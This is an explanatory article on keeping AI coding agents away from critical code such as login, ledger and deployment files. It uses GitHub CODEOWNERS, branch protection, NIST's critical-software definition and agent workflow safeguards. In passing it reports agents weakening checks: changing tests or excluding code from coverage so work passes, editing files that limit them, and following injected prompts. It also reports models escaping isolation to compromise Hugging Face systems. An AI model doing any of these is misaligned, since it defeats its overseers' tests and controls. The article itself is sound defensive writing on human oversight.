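# Reserving critical software components for human authors and owners

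## What it means to reserve code for people

Some software teams let AI coding agents work on most of their code but reserve certain parts for people. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes code changes with little step-by-step direction. For the reserved parts, such as the login code, the deployment configuration or the checks that limit the agents themselves, a person must write the code, approve each change to it, or answer for it when it fails. Most of these are critical components, meaning parts of a system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm or disable other protections.

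Reserving code for people can mean requiring them to write it, approve it or answer for it. These are separate requirements, and they are easy to confuse when discussing how to keep people in charge. The difference is easier to see once one knows how a code change reaches users.

### How a code change reaches users

Suppose an online shop wants its login function to lock an account after five wrong passwords in a row. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of files and their full change history. A developer creates a separate line of work called a branch, edits the function there, and records the result as a commit. At first, AI assistants helped with the editing by suggesting lines or pointing out errors. Kumari explains in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that newer agents take an instruction, work across several files, run the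 tests, and submit the code for review.

Submitting means opening a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before it joins the main code. Agents open their own pull requests and can also work in other people's. GitHub, the largest host of repositories, has an agent called Copilot. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) describes how a developer can call on Copilot in an existing pull request. Copilot edits the code in its own cloud environment, tests the changes and pushes them to that pull request. A person might then have written half of the new login function and an agent the other half.

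A new pull request usually triggers automatic checks, in which the project's servers build the software, run its tests and perhaps scan it for security holes. Somebody then reviews the changed lines and either asks for corrections or approves them.

Reviews are binding mainly when the target branch is protected, meaning that it accepts changes only when set conditions are met. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists conditions that include a minimum number of approvals, passing checks, and approval from a code owner, a person or team listed in the repository as responsible for given files. A project can also have GitHub cancel an approval when new commits arrive, so that nobody can add unreviewed code to an approved pull request. By default, though, administrators are exempt from these restrictions.

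The reviewer no longer has to be a person. Since September 2026, an approval from Copilot can count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default, and administrators who turn it on can choose which file paths Copilot may approve, so a project could allow it for the help pages but not the login code. If Copilot wrote the pull request, though, a developer who reviews it at Copilot's request can't supply the required approval and must find another reviewer, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

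Merging adds the change to the main code. A person can press a button to merge it, or GitHub can do so automatically once all the conditions are met. The shop then deploys the new version by installing it on the machines that serve its customers. Agents now help with this step too. Anthropic found that, over seven months, use of its coding agent, Claude Code, shifted toward deploying and running code, while the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half.

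So in a repository that requires no human approval, the five-attempt limit could go from a one-line instruction to the live shop without anyone reading the code. It is hard to say how often this happens. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, a set of statistics on agents' public work, covers 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, and 44.3% of them had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and the 44.3% could include pull requests that a developer opened under her own name and read in full before merging.

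It seems to be normal for one developer to review an agent's code alone. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025 by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology. In 78.9% of them, a single developer read the agent's code, fixed it and merged it. Even the busiest small projects mostly used one reviewer.

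### Authorship, approval and ownership

Code is human-authored if a person wrote it and no AI system generated it. It is human-approved if a person accepted it before it took effect, whoever wrote it. It is human-owned if the organisation has assigned it to a named person or team who answers for it and whom the organisation expects to understand it. The login change can have any one of these properties and lack the other two:

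- A developer types the five-attempt limit herself. Copilot supplies the only approval, the change merges automatically, and she leaves the company a month later without anyone taking over the login code. A person wrote it, but no one else accepted it and no one answers for it now.
- An agent writes the limit. A developer from another team, clearing a queue of requests, reads it for two minutes and approves. The login code has no assigned owner. When customers find themselves locked out, the record shows who clicked the button, and that developer can fairly reply that login was never his job.
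- An agent writes the limit and another agent approves it, while the company's records list the accounts team as responsible for login. The accounts team will get the call at night. Nobody on it has seen the new lines.

The last case is uncomfortable because owners are expected to understand their code, but stating that expectation doesn't ensure that they do. Code-owner rules are meant to address this by tying ownership to approval, so a change to the login files needs the accounts team's approval. The rules don't govern who writes the change, and they can't make the team read it carefully.

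Experienced users of agents seem to agree that humans should own the code, but they differ in how much of it they read. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines four practitioners, all of whom keep responsibility for the outcome with the human. Armin Ronacher says "AI doesn't own the code" and reviews a lot of it. Mitchell Hashimoto insists on a thorough manual review before AI-written code ships. Another watches the agent's output stream past and looks at key parts, but admits that "most code I don't read", while still thinking hard about architecture and dependencies. All four would call themselves owners, so we can't tell much from that word alone about how well someone knows the code.

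Commit and review records don't help much either. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Yuval Kainan and Carmit Hershman of the software company JFrog point out that commits name an author and reviews name a colleague on the assumption that those people can be questioned later. An agent's session ends and leaves no such person. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record with separate fields for the agent and its model, the human reviewers, and the accountable owner. The owner's name is mandatory and the reviewers' names are optional, so the format allows for code that a person is accountable for but no person has reviewed. The design comes from a vendor, and the paper doesn't report it in operation.

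### How much code AI writes

Most of the figures that companies publish are about who wrote the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In April 2026, Google said that AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that its developers then review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

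Companies report these numbers about themselves, and the numbers are rough. Anthropic's finance chief said "90%-plus" around the time the company published a figure of 80%. Thubron warns in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that some firms count new code, others count shipped code, and others count any work done with AI assistance. Redwood Research had already questioned an earlier claim of 90% at Anthropic in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Anthropic also concedes that lines of code measure only quantity.

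GitHub provides a broader measure. Agents started over 40% of pull requests on its platform in September 2026, up from 17% in March, as Tom's Hardware reports in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*. The figure doesn't show who finished those changes. Still, for a growing number of teams, code from an agent is the default, and they would have to ask for human authorship.

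### Why reserve anything

The most familiar reason to reserve code for people is that errors do more harm in some places than in others. A misaligned button on the shop's help page annoys a few people, while a wrong line in the login function can open every customer's account to strangers. Human attention is scarce, so it makes sense to use it where a mistake would do the most harm. The team that builds Claude Code appears to work this way. According to notes by the developer Simon Willison, an agent lands 65% of the team's product pull requests, and the team relies more and more on automated review for the product's "outer layers", but people still review critical changes by hand.

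The weak point of this reason is its assumption that people catch serious errors. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply, and that requiring humans to review agents' code is a dead end because it gives no meaningful assurance and can't keep up with the volume. Some evidence from Anthropic supports this. In a retrospective look at incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them before release. Its engineers had written that code and missed those bugs. But the automated reviewer would still have missed about two thirds, and Anthropic sells the reviewer. The finding is a decent reason to add AI review to critical code, but it doesn't show that a team can safely remove the people. It also gives little support to the idea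 that code is safer simply because a person typed it, so the harm errors can do is probably a better reason to require human approval than human authorship.

Another reason to reserve code for people is that some code controls what the agents may do. This reason applies only to certain files, and better AI reviewers do less to weaken it. Tests are an example, since an agent that has to make the tests pass can sometimes change them. David MacIver, a programmer, ran into a mild version of this problem with a script that measures how much of his code lacks tests and blocks any increase. The script includes explicit instructions not to raise the limit or edit the script without a human's permission. MacIver (2026) finds that this works "most of the time". But when the agent has to reach full coverage, it still often excludes difficult code from the measurement instead of testing it, and he has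 found no better remedy than human review.

The risk is greater when a file gives access to credentials as well as setting rules. A workflow file on GitHub defines the automatic jobs that run when code changes, and those jobs may have access to passwords and access tokens. GitHub therefore tells reviewers to be especially alert to an agent's edits to these files, and by default a person must approve before any workflow runs on Copilot's changes. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, because it can't find out whether its tests pass until the workflow runs. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this requirement. GitHub offers the option in *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) to those who want faster results "despite the risks".

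In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to stay cut off from the internet during internal security tests got around the controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kainan and Hershman observe that the models' isolation and tool access were properties of the software around them, not of their training. If an agent can edit such software, or approve someone else's edit to it, the limits on the agent hold only as long as the agent respects them.

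The remaining reason is that somebody has to keep understanding the system. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that Anthropic still expects its engineers to understand every line an agent creates, at least for now, because the company sees no other way to prevent unknown vulnerabilities and respond quickly when something breaks. That standard is hard to meet when the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's own account, describes days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why". *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose commits went from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after the arrival of coding agents. Nobody reads 20,000 lines a week carefully for long, so reserving a few components might be a way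 for a team to choose which parts of the system it most needs to understand.

One could reply that people should stop trying to understand code at this level. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) argues that developers may come to maintain a precise statement of what the software should do and leave the code beneath it to agents. In an earlier system, GeneXus, users maintained a model of their application and never read the code generated from it. But GeneXus generated code by fixed rules, while an agent given the same statement twice may write two different programs. Somebody therefore needs a reliable way to check the result, which the paper calls the central unsolved problem. The paper also accepts that in some domains human-maintained code will remain necessary or legally required.

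These reasons don't all apply to the same code or require the same safeguards. Costly errors mainly call for careful approval. Code that governs agents needs a barrier that an agent can't get past by persuasion or by making edits. Understanding may depend on people continuing to write some of the code themselves, though that is an empirical question. An organisation that reserves code therefore has to decide which components to include, given that every addition slows the work down. It also has to check whether the boundary holds under deadline pressure, when administrators can switch it off and when agents work close to it, and whether the people named as owners still understand the code.

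## Which components count as critical: the US government's definition

A team that wants to reserve its critical components first needs a way to identify them. The US government tried to write a general test in 2021, after attackers used SolarWinds software to get into many organisations, including federal agencies. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to define "critical software" so that agencies would know which programs to protect first.

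NIST published its definition that June, and the glossary entry, NIST's *critical software*, still carried it in March 2026. Software is critical if it has, or directly depends on, at least one component with any of these attributes:

- It runs with elevated privilege or manages privileges. Privileges are rights to do what ordinary programs can't, such as reading another user's files.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
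- It controls access to data or to operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.
- It performs a function critical to trust. NIST's *Critical Software Definition*, a page of answers to common questions, explains that this covers security functions such as network control and endpoint security (the protection of individual machines).
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access. A tool that lets an outside technician take over a machine would probably qualify.

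The same page defines "directly depends on" to cover libraries, packages and modules that developers have built into the software and that the software needs to run. The definition excludes the services of otherwise independent products.

Agencies also received a list of product types. Young (2021), in *Protecting Critical Software Through Enhanced Security Measures*, a memo from the White House budget office, told them to identify their critical software within 60 days and to secure an initial set within a year. That set comprised:

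- software that manages identities, credentials and access rights
- operating systems, plus the hypervisors and containers that let one machine run many isolated systems
- browsers
- tools that protect individual machines
- tools that control, protect, monitor or configure networks
- tools that watch how systems are running and analyse the results
- tools that scan machines, or give access to them and configure them, from a distance
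- software for backups, recovery and storage elsewhere

Later phases were to add cloud software, development tools (including those for testing and deployment), start-up firmware, components of operational technology, and software that controls access to data.

The measures in Young's memo cover the use of critical software. They call for keeping unauthorised people out, knowing what is installed, and detecting and recovering from attacks. Neither the measures nor the definition addresses who writes the code. A software team can therefore use the definition to choose components, but has to decide for itself whether people should write them, approve them or take responsibility for them.

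### What later orders changed

Later orders removed many of the provisions surrounding the definition. In January 2025 President Biden signed Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025), which would have required vendors to send the government machine-readable statements that they followed secure practices, with evidence, and officials to check a sample. It also told agencies to prioritise research on the security of AI-generated code. President Trump removed both provisions five months later in *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025). Leiserson (2025) writes in *Rapid Reaction* that the most significant feature of Trump's order is that it doesn't amend Executive Order 14028, the source of the definition.

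In January 2026, the budget office withdrew its rules on vendor statements. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called them "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to set requirements that fit its risks. His memo makes each agency's head ultimately responsible for the security of its software, which amounts to ownership at a very high level. It doesn't mention the 2021 memo that applied the definition. Trump signed another executive order in June 2026. Its aims include modernising information systems and cultivating advanced AI, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

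### The trusted computing base

Computer scientists had an older concept for the parts that matter, the "trusted computing base". The US Defense Department's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, used the term for all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a system's security policy. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992), Butler Lampson and colleagues described it more practically, saying that everything outside the base can misbehave without affecting security.

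That suggests a test for any file. The team assumes that the file is as wrong or as malicious as it could be, and that everything else works. If the system's security rules still hold, the file is outside the trusted computing base. "Trusted" here means that security depends on the part, whether or not the part deserves trust.

Designers want the base small because somebody has to examine it. James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force listed three requirements for a mechanism that checks access: nobody can tamper with it, every request must go through it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The third requirement matters a great deal when agents write most of the code. A team can read a few thousand lines closely, and with a small base, few changes have to wait for a person.

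A team can apply NIST's attributes to a product without knowing its purpose, but it can define the trusted computing base only after writing down the rules that must hold.

### A payment service under both tests

A hypothetical payment service has 50,000 lines of code in six directories. Its team has settled on three rules: only an account's owner can see it or spend from it; money never appears or vanishes, so every debit has a matching credit; and nobody outside the service can read card numbers.

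| Directory | Lines | NIST's attributes | Trusted computing base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| login | 3,000 | Controls access to data | Inside | Reserved |
| encryption | 1,000 | Critical to trust | Inside | Reserved |
| deployment | 2,000 | Elevated privilege | Inside, since it can replace all the other code | Reserved |
| ledger | 6,000 | None clearly | Inside, because of the rule on debits and credits | Reserved |
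| tests | 14,000 | None; not part of the live service | Outside the live service, but can let bad code into it | Borderline |
| web pages | 24,000 | None clearly | Payment form inside, help pages outside | Borderline |

The tests give different results for the ledger. It adds and subtracts, but it doesn't grant rights or protect a network, and on NIST's reading of "critical to trust" it isn't a security function. Yet a single sign error could credit customers when they spend money. A payment company that relied on the attributes and left its ledger unreserved would be making a serious mistake.

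Tests are a borderline case because a bad test does harm only when the team relies on it to catch a bad change. An agent that can edit both the login code and its tests can change the tests so that bad code passes. This matters less if a person reads every login change closely. A team that reviews changes less closely when the tests pass should also reserve the tests that cover the four reserved directories and the script that runs them. Similarly, files that configure the coding agents belong with the deployment code because they control what an agent can change.

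The web pages need splitting, because the payment form handles card numbers before the encryption code does, and one added line of code could send them to a stranger. A sensible team would move the form into its own directory.

### What the dependency clause adds

So far the table has used only the attributes, which pick out login, encryption and deployment. These make up 6,000 lines, or 12% of the code. The definition also covers software that directly depends on a component with one of the attributes. Suppose the ledger uses the encryption code to scramble account numbers, and the web pages have the login code built in to show who is signed in. Both then count as critical, and the total rises to 36,000 lines, or 72%, including the help pages. The ledger counts because it uses the encryption code, not because it handles money.

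When the definition came out, *What Does NIST's Definition of Critical Software Mean*, from the software company Sonatype, questioned whether any software would fall outside it, since nearly all software touches a network or handles data through some component. NIST softens the effect a little. It treats a product with a critical function as critical as a whole, but accepts that the product may contain distinct components that neither have the attributes nor directly support the critical function, and it lets a vendor limit its statement about security to the relevant components. Treating the whole product as critical makes sense for a buyer, who acquires all of it anyway, but a list that covers 72% of the code is close to useless for a team deciding which files an agent can edit.

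The clause is also awkward for this purpose because it adds software that uses a critical component, while a team that wants to protect its login code should worry at least as much about the code that login relies on. Suppose the login code locks an account for an hour after five wrong passwords and calls a small date helper to work out when the hour is up. If an agent rewrites the helper and confuses seconds with milliseconds, the lock might last under four seconds, even though nobody has touched a reserved file. The helper fails the trusted-computing-base test, but it has none of NIST's attributes, since it has no privileges and controls no access.

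Following dependencies downward creates its own problem, because each dependency has others beneath it. The helper relies on a time library, which relies on the operating system, and so on down to the processor. No payment company can reserve all that, but it can design the reserved code to rely on little. The team could move the few lines of date arithmetic into the login directory, or have the login code reject any lock shorter than an hour. It could run the encryption code as a separate program that answers only two or three kinds of request, so that a mistake in the ledger can't expose the keys.

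The payment team lists every file that could break one of the three rules. It then follows the calls those files make, and reserves each helper, replaces it or checks its output. The list is too long once the named owners can no longer carefully read every change to the listed files. It is then usually better to redesign the code so that fewer files can break a rule, because hurrying the reviewers defeats the purpose.

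### Does harm depend on where a file sits?

A list of directories may not be a reliable way to identify critical code, because the harm a function can do also depends on what uses it. A function that rounds currency amounts is harmless when a web page uses it to show an estimate, but it moves real money when the ledger uses it to settle a payment.

*Latest OMB Memo Doubles Down on Flawed NIST Critical Software Standards*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, objects that the government's initial categories amount to infrastructure software and security tools, and leave out the applications that run a nuclear plant, manage elections or process social security payments. The writer would start from a 2013 definition of critical infrastructure, which is based on how much damage a failure would do to the country.

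NIST defines critical software by what the software does, and rejected the option of letting agencies decide what is critical from how they use it. Agencies have a separate programme for "high value assets", the systems and information they can't carry out their missions without, and safety-critical systems often have their own rules. An agency can also ask a vendor for the same assurances about any other product that matters to it. This division of labour is reasonable for a government, because one body can classify operating systems once for every buyer. A single company has no second programme to cover systems such as its ledger, so it has to consider use as well as function.

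A directory list is less effective against harmful changes that touch no reserved file. Suppose an agent adds a "send again" button to the web pages, and the new code sends the ledger a request to repeat a transfer without checking that the person clicking owns the account. If the ledger accepts the request without its own check, money leaves the wrong account, and the owners of the ledger never see the code change. Anderson's requirement that no request can bypass the check prevents this, because the ledger must verify ownership itself on every transfer, however the request arrives. The faulty button then produces an error message. A directory list therefore protects the ledger only if the system is designed to enforce such checks.

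People can also evade a list of critical components. The Infosecurity writer expects agencies to avoid the definition because of the work it brings. A developer with a deadline is tempted in the same way to put a new refund function among the web pages, where nobody has to approve it.

Judging every change by its context would deal with some of this, but a person or an AI system would have to judge each one. If an AI system decides which changes need a person, it becomes part of the trusted computing base. A list of paths is crude, but people can read it in advance and ordinary software can enforce it. It seems best to treat the list as a minimum and let reviewers add individual changes.

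### Could proof replace human authorship?

Another objection is that even if the list is right, the components on it need not be reserved for human authors. On this view, if a team can prove mathematically that its login code is correct, it shouldn't matter whether a person or an agent wrote it.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported proving the kernel correct. They wrote a specification of about 4,900 lines that defines precisely what each kernel operation may do, then proved in steps that roughly 8,700 lines of C code never violate it. A program called Isabelle checked every step. Earlier testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof work found another 144.

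Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Some 11 of those 20 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The proof was around 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. At the same rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof of the payment service's 6,000-line ledger would take between seven and eight person-years. This estimate is very rough, because a ledger is a different kind of program and the figures are for human labour in 2009. Agents that write proofs could greatly reduce the labour needed.

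If they do, the objection is a strong one against reserving *authorship*. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step whoever wrote it, so a team could let an agent write both the code and the proof, and trust only the checker. The team would then have better reason to trust the code than if it relied on a person's name on the commit.

People would still have to judge whether the proofs cover the right rules. Suppose an agent proves that the ledger obeys the second rule, that every debit has a matching credit. A transfer of every customer's balance to a thief would satisfy that rule. The proof is valid, but the team forgot to ask for the rule about who can spend. Similarly, a proof that five wrong passwords lock an account doesn't cover the password-reset page unless somebody included it.

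A proof also depends on assumptions about everything beneath the code. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (which turns C into machine instructions), the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. Someone has to decide whether the remaining assumptions hold on the machines being used.

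When code is proved to meet its specification, the part to reserve for humans shifts from the code to the specification and its assumptions. This leaves less to read, though perhaps the reduction is smaller than one would hope. seL4's specification is more than half as long as its C code, and it is written in a mathematical language that few programmers read. The payment team would need an owner who can read a list of proved properties and notice which one is missing.

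## GitHub's code owners and protected files

A list of critical files has no effect unless software acts on it. On GitHub, the list is usually a text file called CODEOWNERS, which matches file paths with the people responsible for them. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that each line holds a pattern followed by one or more usernames or teams. When someone opens a pull request that changes a file matching a pattern, GitHub asks the owners listed for that pattern to review it.

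A request for a code owner's review blocks merging only if an administrator protects the main branch and requires approval from code owners. Otherwise anyone with permission to merge can ignore the request.

### A file for the payment service

The payment service from the previous section could start with this file:

```
*                     @paycorp/developers
/login/               @paycorp/security
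/encryption/          @paycorp/security
/deployment/          @paycorp/platform
/ledger/              @paycorp/ledger
/tests/login/         @paycorp/security
/web/payment-form/    @paycorp/security
/.github/             @paycorp/platform
```

The asterisk on the top line matches every file, so the developers team owns whatever the other lines don't cover. When several patterns match a file, GitHub uses only the last one in the list. The file `login/lockout.ts`, which contains the account lockout code, matches both the asterisk and `/login/`. The `/login/` line comes later, so the security team owns the file.

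Now suppose the web team wants to keep an eye on everything in TypeScript, the language of the service's web pages, and somebody adds a line at the bottom:

```
*.ts                  @paycorp/web
```

The login code is also in TypeScript. `login/lockout.ts` now matches three patterns, and the new one is last, so the security team no longer owns the file. The same is true of any TypeScript in the encryption code, the ledger and the payment form. The mistake is easy to miss because the syntax is valid and GitHub still requires an owner's approval, which the web team can now give. The security team stops getting review requests for these files and is unlikely to notice.

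Moving the new line up to second place would fix the problem. A team can check for it by opening a file on GitHub and hovering over the shield icon in the file's header to see the owner and the CODEOWNERS line that assigned that owner.

Smaller mistakes can have the same effect. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax, so a typo in the `/login/` line would leave the developers team as the owner of the login code. If a line names a team that doesn't exist or can't write to the repository, GitHub assigns no owner. Paths are also case sensitive, so `/Login/` wouldn't match the login directory.

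Listing more owners doesn't make the rule stricter. If the login line named both the security team and the accounts team, either could approve alone. A company that wants approval from both can use a separate rule, introduced in November 2025, that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for given paths (GitHub, 2025). According to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), its patterns can also exclude files, which CODEOWNERS patterns can't. This rule is a setting, not a file in the repository, so an agent can't weaken it by editing code.

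### Who owns the CODEOWNERS file

By default, anyone who can write to the repository can edit CODEOWNERS. GitHub reads the version on the branch that a pull request would merge into, so an agent can't avoid the security team's review by removing the team from CODEOWNERS in the same pull request that rewrites the login code. But if nobody has to approve edits to CODEOWNERS, the agent could remove the team in one pull request and rewrite the login code in the next.

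GitHub advises teams to assign an owner to the `CODEOWNERS` file itself. It says the safest arrangement is to keep the file in the `.github` directory and make the repository's owner the code owner of either the file or the whole directory. The location matters because GitHub looks for `CODEOWNERS` in `.github`, then at the top level of the repository, then in `docs`, and uses the first one it finds. If a team kept the file at the top level and protected only that file, somebody could add a second `CODEOWNERS` file in `.github`, and GitHub would use the new one instead.

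In the payment service, the platform team owns `.github`. This gives it indirect control over the login code, because it can approve an edit that removes the security team as an owner. The platform team would also have to notice what `*.ts` does when the web team proposes it. Requiring approval from both platform and security for `.github` might be wiser, since every other reservation in the file depends on that directory.

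### Who can approve an agent's change

Suppose a member of the security team asks Copilot to change the login lockout. Although she is a code owner, her approval doesn't count on a pull request she asked Copilot to make, so another member of her team has to approve it. If she instead runs an agent on her computer and opens the pull request from her account, GitHub treats her as the author, and authors can't approve their own pull requests.

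Either way, the change needs a second person. This is good, but it makes a component with only one owner awkward to maintain, because the owner needs an exemption to merge anything her agent writes. Each reserved directory should have at least two people who know it well enough to review it.

Some organisations also follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a standard for protecting software against tampering on its way to users. At the highest level for source code in version 1.2, two trusted persons, defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. The submitter can be one of the two, so a developer who submits an agent's code under her own name needs one colleague to approve it. If the agent's own account submits the code, two people must review it. If a repository requires only one approval, a pull request from Copilot could therefore satisfy the repository's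 GitHub settings without meeting this level of SLSA.

### Who can get around the rule

Administrators are exempt from branch protection by default and can give other people or apps permission to bypass it. When people with such an exemption edit a file on the website, GitHub now suggests a new branch, and if they commit directly to the protected branch anyway, it warns them that they are bypassing rules (GitHub, 2023). Previously, the commit went through without notice. The warning helps an administrator who has forgotten about her exemption, but it doesn't stop one who is in a hurry. It also doesn't help with an agent that works with an administrator's credentials, which may have the same exemption.

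A reviewer who finds a fault can block the merge by requesting changes, but until recently anyone with write access could dismiss that review, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Administrators can now choose who can dismiss reviews under rulesets, GitHub's newer system for protecting branches. GitHub's *Restrict review dismissals with protected branches* describes a similar control that the older system already had. Dismissing an objection doesn't supply a missing approval, so a change to the login code would still need approval from someone on the security team, but a team that relies on objections alone is more exposed.

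### Approval without authorship

CODEOWNERS can enforce approval, but it cannot enforce human authorship. GitHub allows or blocks a merge based on which files changed, who owns them and who approved. If a developer has an agent rewrite `login/lockout.ts` and commits the result under her own name, GitHub treats the change as if she had written it herself. Even when Copilot's account opens the pull request, making the code's origin visible, a CODEOWNERS pattern cannot be limited to changes made by agents. A company that wants people to write its login code must either rely on developers to follow that policy or stop agents before they edit the file.

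Software can also give the approval. Copilot's approvals can count toward the required number, as the first section explained, and other companies sell reviewers that approve changes. CodeRabbit's automatic approvals are off by default and come with conditions. Even so, anyone who plans to use them should worry that, according to its manual, CodeRabbit can approve a pull request without reviewing it if the team's filters exclude every changed file. It withholds approval in that case only if the team has set a limit on risk.

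A bot's approval shouldn't satisfy the requirement for a code owner unless the bot's account is listed as one. This is possible because CODEOWNERS accepts usernames, which can belong to automated accounts. GitHub recommends that reviewers built with its own agent tools only comment or request changes, unless a team deliberately gives them credentials that can approve. For reserved code, a team should check that every listed account belongs to a person and that every listed team contains only people.

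### Protected files in GitHub Agentic Workflows

CODEOWNERS takes effect once a pull request exists, but GitHub Agentic Workflows can block an agent's change before then. It lets a team write instructions in ordinary language and have an agent carry them out automatically, for example every night or whenever a user reports a bug. It entered public preview in June 2026, according to Main Branch.

By default the agent runs in isolation with read-only access to the repository. It can't push code, so it records the changes it wants. According to GitHub, a separate job with its own permissions then checks and applies those changes. The agent can't dispute or edit the check during its run, because the check happens after the agent has finished and in a place it doesn't control.

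Part of that check concerns protected files. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* announces three categories:

- Dependency manifests, the files that list which outside code a program uses, such as `package.json` and `go.mod`.
- Instruction files for agents, such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`.
- Security configuration for the repository, including everything in `.github`.

The manual then adds a fourth group, which includes CODEOWNERS itself. GitHub also protects common documents such as `README.md`, because agents often read them for context, and any top-level directory whose name begins with a dot, because tools often keep their settings there. GitHub says it aims to stop an agent from changing dependencies, automatic jobs or its own instructions, whether by accident or through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in text that the agent reads.

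A team can choose among four policies:

| Policy | What happens when an agent changes a protected file |
|---|---|
| `blocked` | The operation fails and no pull request appears |
| `fallback-to-issue` | GitHub opens an issue asking a person to review the change before there is a pull request |
| `request-review` | GitHub opens the pull request with a warning and a review that requests changes |
| `allowed` | The change goes ahead like any other |

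Teams can also exempt single files. If an agent's job is to update the list of changes in each release, its team can exempt `CHANGELOG.md` and keep the rest of the protection.

The default categories don't cover the payment service's login code or ledger. They protect files that control agents or bring in outside code, because GitHub can identify those files by name in any repository. It can't identify the directory that handles a company's money this way, so the team needs the allow-list, a setting called `allowed-files`. If the team allows only `web/help/**`, the agent can edit the help pages, and GitHub refuses any change that touches another file, including ordinary code.

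An allow-list is safer here than a list of forbidden paths because it also covers files that don't exist yet. If a developer moves the lockout code to a new directory, the agent still can't edit it there. The policy on protected files still applies, so an agent can edit `package.json` only if the allow-list includes it and that policy permits the change.

### How the default changed

Many teams never change a default, so the default policy matters. The 25 May 2026 version of the manual gives `blocked` as the default and doesn't list `request-review`. Documentation changes from that month describe a move to `request-review`, and GitHub's *Frontmatter Reference*, the full list of settings, now gives it as the default for new pull requests. A copy of GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* from 5 June still gives `blocked`, but it is probably out of date, because it lacks the fourth group of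 files that the May version already had.

GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), dated 25 May, mentions neither the new default nor a reason for it, though it covers changes as small as a shortened FAQ page. One possible reason is that an agent has to edit a dependency manifest to add a library, and under `blocked` this makes the whole patch fail, including the useful code in it. Teams that often ran into this would be tempted to switch to `allowed`, which is worse than either default. When `blocked` stops a change, the error report includes the lines a team would need to switch to `fallback-to-issue`.

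Under the new default, a person must still review and manually merge any pull request in which an agent has changed a protected file. GitHub won't merge it automatically, and an agent with permission to merge can't merge it either, even if every approval and check is in place.

But the barrier is now a review, which people can dismiss. In a repository that hasn't restricted dismissals, any developer with write access could dismiss the review and merge a change to `AGENTS.md`, unless another rule required an owner's approval. A workflow can also let its agent dismiss reviews submitted by the workflow's own account, which may include this one. The warning in the pull request should still prevent the agent from merging, but people looking at the pull request would no longer see an open objection. A team that wants a firm block can write `blocked` into its settings, which would also keep the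 block in place if the default changes again.

The merge feature, which GitHub calls experimental, has a setting that comes closer to reserving approval for people. A team can list people's usernames, and at least one of those people must have approved the exact version the agent is trying to merge. The approver can't be the pull request's author or the account that does the merging. However, the author is often an automated account, so the person who wrote the agent's instructions may still be able to approve the result. If the list is empty, the setting requires no approval.

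### When an agent edits 400 directories

Path rules work best when most changes stay in one part of the code. *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet*, a blog post on tianpan.co, argues that agents don't follow this pattern the way human developers did. A developer who works on billing mostly edits billing files, and warns her colleagues before touching theirs. An agent told to replace an outdated logging function everywhere might edit 400 directories in an afternoon, and GitHub then asks forty teams to approve a change that none of them expected. One slow team can hold up the whole pull request. Meanwhile other people keep changing the code, so someone has to update the pull request and ask for the reviews again.

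The post proposes to route changes by risk as well as by path. The person who launched the agent, whom it calls the sponsor, would review the change before anyone else hears about it. After that, the amount of review would depend on the directory:

- Generated files and formatting need only passing tests and the sponsor's approval.
- Ordinary application code gets an automated review, then one person from the owning team looks at the decisions that call for judgement.
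- Login, billing and other sensitive code gets a full review by the owning team, and no automatic merge.

These levels still depend on paths, so the proposal mostly refines CODEOWNERS rather than replacing it. GitHub's rule on required reviewers can already implement part of it, for example by requiring two approvals from the security team for `/login/` and none for generated files, but the rule can't depend on who launched the agent. The post also proposes less scrutiny for sponsors with a good record in the area, which seems risky for reserved code because mistakes in their earlier merges may not have been found yet.

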